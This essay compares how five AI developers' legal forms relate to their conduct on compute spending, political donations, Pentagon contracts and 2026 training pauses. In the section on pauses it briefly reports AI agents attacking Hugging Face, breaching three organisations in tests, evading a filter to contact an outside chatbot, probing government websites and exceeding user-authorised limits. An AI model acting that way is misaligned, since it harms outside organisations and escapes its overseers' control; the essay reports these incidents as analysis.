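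Anthropic could answer much of the objection without leaving the frontier. It could announce in advance how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down, which test results would make it stop even without a lead, and the most computing capacity it would use. The trustees would then have a definite promise to enforce through the directors they elect, instead of having to judge each expansion against the long-term benefit of humanity.

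## AI companies of different legal form compared on the same conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with three developers that have no trust, foundation or public benefit duty. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. All five train large models, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and want the same chips. If legal form changes what a developer seeks, OpenAI and Anthropic should act differently from the other three when all five face the same choice.

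The stated purposes of AI companies with different legal forms hardly differ. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares them. Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", which resembles the wording of Anthropic's charter, although no law obliges Google's directors to balance that aim against profit.

| Company | Legal form | Who controls the votes | Body meant to guard the purpose |
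|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | The Foundation and its safety committee |
| Anthropic | PBC | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders hold 50.1% of other votes | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google | Ordinary company, owned by Alphabet | Alphabet's founders | None |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg, with over 60% | None |
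| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | Musk, with 85.1% before SpaceX listed | None |

The figure for Zuckerberg's voting share comes from Renta's *Who Will Control AI?* (2025), and the figure for Musk's comes from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all give insiders shares with extra votes, a practice that Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* traces to Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic's founders have a similar voting majority through their special share. So founders can outvote the other shareholders on most matters at four of the five companies, and Anthropic is the only one of the five where a separate body elects most of the board.

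### Spending on computing capacity

No single measure of computing spending covers all five companies. Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts the company has signed. OpenAI's figure is a forecast for investors that CNBC reported in February 2026. Alphabet's is its plan for 2026, which it raised in July (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026), and Meta's is a forecast it published with its results in January. The figure for xAI is the AI part of SpaceX's capital spending, from Sriram's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

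| Company | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $600 billion by 2030 | Expected spending on computing |
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion over several years | Purchases and leases already agreed, nearly all for computing |
| Google | $195–205 billion in 2026 | Alphabet's capital spending on all its businesses |
| Meta | $115–135 billion in 2026 | Meta's capital spending, including some lease payments |
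| xAI | $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | SpaceX's capital spending on AI, including capacity it rents out |

Adding these figures together would count some computers twice, as capital spending at SpaceX and as a commitment at Anthropic. SpaceX makes most of its AI revenue by renting data centres to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Axios reported that Anthropic's contract is worth $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that much throughout the third quarter, it paid $3.75 billion, about half of SpaceX's AI revenue of $7.6 billion.

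OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations with a mission guardian, but OpenAI spent about twice as much relative to its revenue. It lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to the filing that Lévesque cites, so it spent about $1.04. Revenue growth probably explains more of that gap than anything in their charters.

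xAI's spending is also rising quickly. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $7.72 billion in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, and had more than doubled by the third. Reports conflict on what comes next. Sriram reports that SpaceX expects total capital spending to stay near the third-quarter level of $19.6 billion, while Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* attributes to its finance chief a forecast of $35–40 billion for the fourth quarter alone.

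None of the five has chosen to fall behind in computing capacity. Legal form seems to have had more effect on where the money comes from. Google and Meta can pay for much of their capacity from advertising profits, and SpaceX has income from satellite internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business, so they depend more on investors and suppliers. These two are therefore the most exposed to financial pressure, and they are also the two with bodies meant to resist it. If they end up behaving like Google, the pressure may have cancelled out a real effect of their legal form.

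### Election money

American companies can influence elections through super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic announced the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a leading donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state regulation of AI and had raised more than $125 million by January.

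Musk spent far more. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an opinion article in The Business Times, puts his contributions to Republican campaigns in 2026 at almost half a billion dollars. He and Brockman both gave their own money, and Musk has many interests besides xAI. Counting only company donations would make OpenAI and xAI look restrained, but including their leaders' donations would make them look like the most active of the five. Federal lobbying totals are hard to compare for a different reason, which is that Google's and Meta's also cover advertising, competition law and children's safety.

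Mukunda's Bloomberg column *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, published in Bulgarian, describes the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district as a proxy war. Companies or their leaders, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, supported different candidates, and AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, so legal form cannot explain why people from the two companies took opposite sides.

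Commercial interest explains some of these positions better. Meta lets anyone download the weights (the numerical settings that make a model work) of some of its models. In July it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in an open letter calling for wider use of such models, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. The split was partly between companies and their own staff. Four days after that letter, employees of leading AI companies published another, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. It attracted more than 1,300 signatures.

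Anthropic's donation fits its mission, since stricter rules would also apply to its competitors. But it also bought influence over the rules that govern Anthropic, and an established developer can often afford compliance better than a new one. A public benefit duty gives directors a reason to support regulation, but no reason to stay out of politics. OpenAI and Anthropic have a legal duty to the public and DeepMind does not, but Mukunda notes that executives from all three attended a recent G7 summit, where governments treated them as equals.

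### Military contracts

In mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. At the time, OpenAI was a capped-profit company, Anthropic a public benefit corporation with a trust, Google an ordinary company and xAI a former benefit corporation. Meta had no such contract but had already opened its models to American national security agencies and was developing headsets for soldiers with Anduril, a weapons company. OpenAI was also working with Anduril, on defences against drones.

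The companies diverged in early 2026, when Anthropic refused terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. xAI had accepted those terms. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work and said this agreement, too, contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Of the four contractors, only Anthropic put existing business at risk.

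Google made a comparable sacrifice without any guardian in 2018, when it chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. It then promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. Staff with rare skills can therefore make an ordinary company give up military work, at least for a time. Anthropic's researchers have the same kind of influence, which may help explain its refusal.

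### Who stopped training in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed something. Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

| Restraint | What preceded it | Reported part of a mission guardian |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | The safety committee was to oversee the investigation |
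| Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks (announced 31 August) | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | None |
| OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models (by 25 September) | An agent's escape from internet limits, or probes of government websites | None |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | None |
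| Meta delayed a Muse model (disclosed by 15 September) | Concerns about safety and security | Meta has no such body |

OpenAI's August pause affected training intended to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. The pause may have delayed later models, but it did not hold up the release of OpenAI's main product for long.

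The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Press reports differed on the cause. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had evaded a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both agencies linked the pause to an incident, and neither credited it to the OpenAI Foundation.

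Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the biggest sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays that the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. But a company of any legal form would hesitate to sell such a model, because a customer's agent might break into another firm's systems. OpenAI also already faced investigations over the Hugging Face attack. It may have shelved the model for the sake of its mission or out of ordinary caution about lawsuits.

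Anthropic also paused some training, as well as outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Like OpenAI's pause, this followed an incident. Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that its models had breached three organisations.

Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse AI over safety concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026). He controls Meta's shares, so nobody could have forced the delay on him through a vote. He may have wanted to show that Meta could manage its own risks without a general slowdown. Whatever his reasons, he delayed a model at a company with no trustee, foundation or public benefit duty.

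The companies whose models had attacked outsiders stopped the most, as expected if incidents caused the pauses. If legal form had caused them, OpenAI and Anthropic should have held back while Meta went ahead. Meta's delay fits neither explanation perfectly, but it shows that a company can delay a model without a guardian's involvement.

A guardian could still have influenced these decisions without anyone reporting it. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, so managers who expected a halt might have held the release back themselves. The clearest support for this is that the committee had requested two delays before the summer, according to its chair. Anthropic's trust also reportedly agreed with the founders' decision to hold back a model. The managers were willing to wait in both cases, and nobody has reported a 2026 case in which a guardian stopped managers who were determined to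 proceed.

### xAI's abandoned status and DeepMind's failed bid

xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, a month later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, quotes its purpose, which was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. Those are stricter requirements than Delaware's, although the report may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information.

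xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. Six months later it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where it described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation. It repeated the claim in May 2025. The change became public that August, about fifteen months after it happened.

xAI's conduct did not clearly change when it stopped being a benefit corporation. It was raising at least $1 billion while it had that status and raised much larger sums afterwards, but a young AI company would probably have done the same under either form. If the status had noticeably restrained xAI, outsiders might have seen a change when it ended, but the evidence is limited because xAI was private and they saw little of its decisions. The status also lasted only thirteen months, so it had little time to affect xAI's conduct.

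The merger with SpaceX probably changed xAI's incentives more. The February 2026 merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion*, 2026). It gave xAI access to SpaceX's income and, after the listing in June, to public investors' money. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that AI revenue then overtook revenue from Starlink, the satellite internet service. Most of that AI revenue is rent for computing capacity, so Musk's company now profits when rivals such as Anthropic need more of it. That gives the company a reason to want the whole industry to grow, even if its own models fall behind.

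DeepMind tried to move in the other direction after Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) that DeepMind's managers negotiated for years for an independent legal structure. One idea was a form that nonprofits use, because the managers thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so in April 2021. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

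DeepMind had little bargaining power with Google. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and Google paid for its researchers and computers. Its managers could have resigned, but they would have left most of the laboratory's work behind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and the combined laboratory now builds the Gemini models, which are central to Google's products.

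DeepMind's failed bid for independence may have affected military work. According to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* (2024), DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise when Google bought the company that nobody would use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. In 2024, about 200 employees signed a letter complaining that Google was selling AI to militaries. An independent DeepMind could have refused to supply the technology, but as a subsidiary it could only object. However, DeepMind would have needed money from someone, so its independence might not have lasted, and OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract even though it was independent.

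Google resisted independence for DeepMind for years, which suggests it expected the change in legal form to matter. It stood to lose control over DeepMind's technology and priorities. xAI, by contrast, dropped a duty that had left Musk's control intact, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year. In these two cases, the companies cared far more about who made the decisions than about the purpose stated in the charter.

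### AI Now's conclusion about financial interest

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* on 19 November 2026 through the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She sets out the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, checks each against the company's practices, and then looks for ways outsiders could enforce the company's mission. Because OpenAI has changed form several times, she can also compare structures over time.

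Lévesque concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to AI being capital-intensive. A company that must keep raising money to train and run its models cannot risk displeasing its funders, whatever its charter requires. In *Coming Soon* (2026), the notice announcing the study, she adds that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

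She says a listing also gives outsiders new tools. Public companies must disclose more, and campaigners can buy shares and press for changes. Securities law might also let investors sue a company that misled them about its safety practices. These tools would work equally well against Google or Meta because they depend on a company being listed, not on its purpose. But they mainly protect people who lost money on the shares, and they would not help someone harmed by a company that had described its risks accurately.

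Much of the conduct described above supports Lévesque's view. All five companies are buying as much computing capacity as they can, OpenAI removed its profit caps when investors insisted, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with that view. One could reply that the refusal served the company's finances in the long run, but almost any sacrifice can be explained that way, so the explanation is little help in judging incentives.

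A second difficulty is that competition may be hiding a difference in motive, as it seems to have done among health insurers with small market shares. In a close race between AI developers, a company that would like to slow down may be unable to, and so behave like one that never wanted to. Any difference would appear when a developer had a comfortable lead. Lévesque's finding is therefore strong evidence that legal form does not withstand present pressures, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on what the companies' leaders want.

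### Companies run for a mission and companies that fund a charity

The legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg (2025) also expect form to make a difference, but they divide companies differently. *Is It Really About Purpose?* distinguishes two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. In the income-generating model, the business earns money for a charity and otherwise operates like its competitors, as Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg do. In the socially oriented model, the business itself carries out the mission, such as employing disadvantaged people or developing safe AI, and the nonprofit controls it to stop investors from turning it towards profit.

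An income-generating company may keep too much money in the business and give the charity too little, but Eldar and Ørberg consider this risk fairly small because the charity and the investors both want steady profits. A socially oriented company faces a larger risk, since its mission often costs money and outside investors would prefer to drop the mission. The outdoor clothing maker Patagonia combines the two models by passing its profits to a nonprofit, while a separate trust makes sure that the business itself protects the environment.

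Eldar and Ørberg applied the distinction to AI in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They argue that OpenAI began as a socially oriented company and that the 2025 restructuring made it mainly an income-generating one. The OpenAI Foundation can now spend its share of the profits on curing diseases, so directors can justify a Pentagon contract as a way to raise money for a good cause. Anthropic's directors have a harder time justifying the same contract because the company's trust has no right to profits and makes no grants, so they must defend the contract as a contribution to safe AI.

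Legal form could change a decision without anyone enforcing it. Suppose a contract would bring in $100 million but slightly increase the danger from AI. OpenAI's directors could point to about $26 million in added value for the Foundation, if the contract raised the company's value by the full amount. An Anthropic trustee has no such benefit to weigh against the danger. OpenAI's arrangement might make its directors more comfortable with a risky contract than an ordinary company's directors would be, since they could believe that the grants' benefit to patients outweighs the harm.

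The argument has weaknesses. Eldar and Ørberg published it in April 2026, after the dispute with the Pentagon, so they were explaining an outcome they already knew. Anthropic had accepted the same kind of contract as OpenAI the year before, under nearly the same structure. OpenAI also keeps features of a socially oriented company, such as the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Patagonia's mixed model may be a closer match than Novo Nordisk's.

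The distinction also fits only part of the companies' conduct. It is consistent with their different responses to the Pentagon, but it does not explain why both spend heavily on computing capacity or why both announced pauses after incidents. Supporters could answer that computing capacity serves either model, as a source of income at OpenAI and as a means of studying frontier models at Anthropic, but they would then be conceding that neither model gives a company a reason to stay small.

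Eldar and Ørberg want regulators to treat the two models differently, with stricter oversight for socially oriented companies that have outside investors. Their longer article, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025), argues that guardians most need independence from investors, and that the law puts too much emphasis on independence from founders and donors. They point out that American law tightly restricts private foundations, which may own a whole business only if it has no outside investors and gives all its income to charity. OpenAI's nonprofit is a public charity, so those restrictions never applied to it.

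Prioritising independence from investors makes sense if the danger is that profit will displace the mission, but it makes less sense if the danger is the pursuit of power, because founders seek control too. Such independence would not have restrained Musk in 2017, when he wanted control of OpenAI. It also would not restrain the founders of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, whose extra votes already protect them from investors.

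### Why five companies cannot settle the question

Unlike the other three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have mission guardians, lack an older business that could pay for their computers, and made the models that caused the best-known incidents of 2026. Any of these differences could explain a difference in conduct between the two groups. A researcher can't separate them using these five companies, because none is, for example, a PBC with a profitable search engine, or an ordinary company that relies on new investment and has had similar incidents.

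The companies also have many ties to one another. Google competes with Anthropic but owns more than $100 billion of its stock. Both rent computing capacity from SpaceX, and Nairametrics puts Google's reported agreement at $30 billion. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has bought shares in Anthropic. Musk co-founded OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders used to work. If these companies act alike, they may be responding to the same investors, suppliers and habits of thought, so five similar decisions provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

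Finally, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose their companies' legal forms, so their worries about AI could explain both the form and the conduct. Weiss doubts that start-ups without the same star power would adopt such structures, which suggests that fame made the choice easier. A form that the law imposed on several companies at once would be more informative. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the US Senate in November 2026, has voiced support for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies, The Business Times reports. That would change who gains from growth at all of them at once, whatever their legal form and whether or not their founders wanted it.
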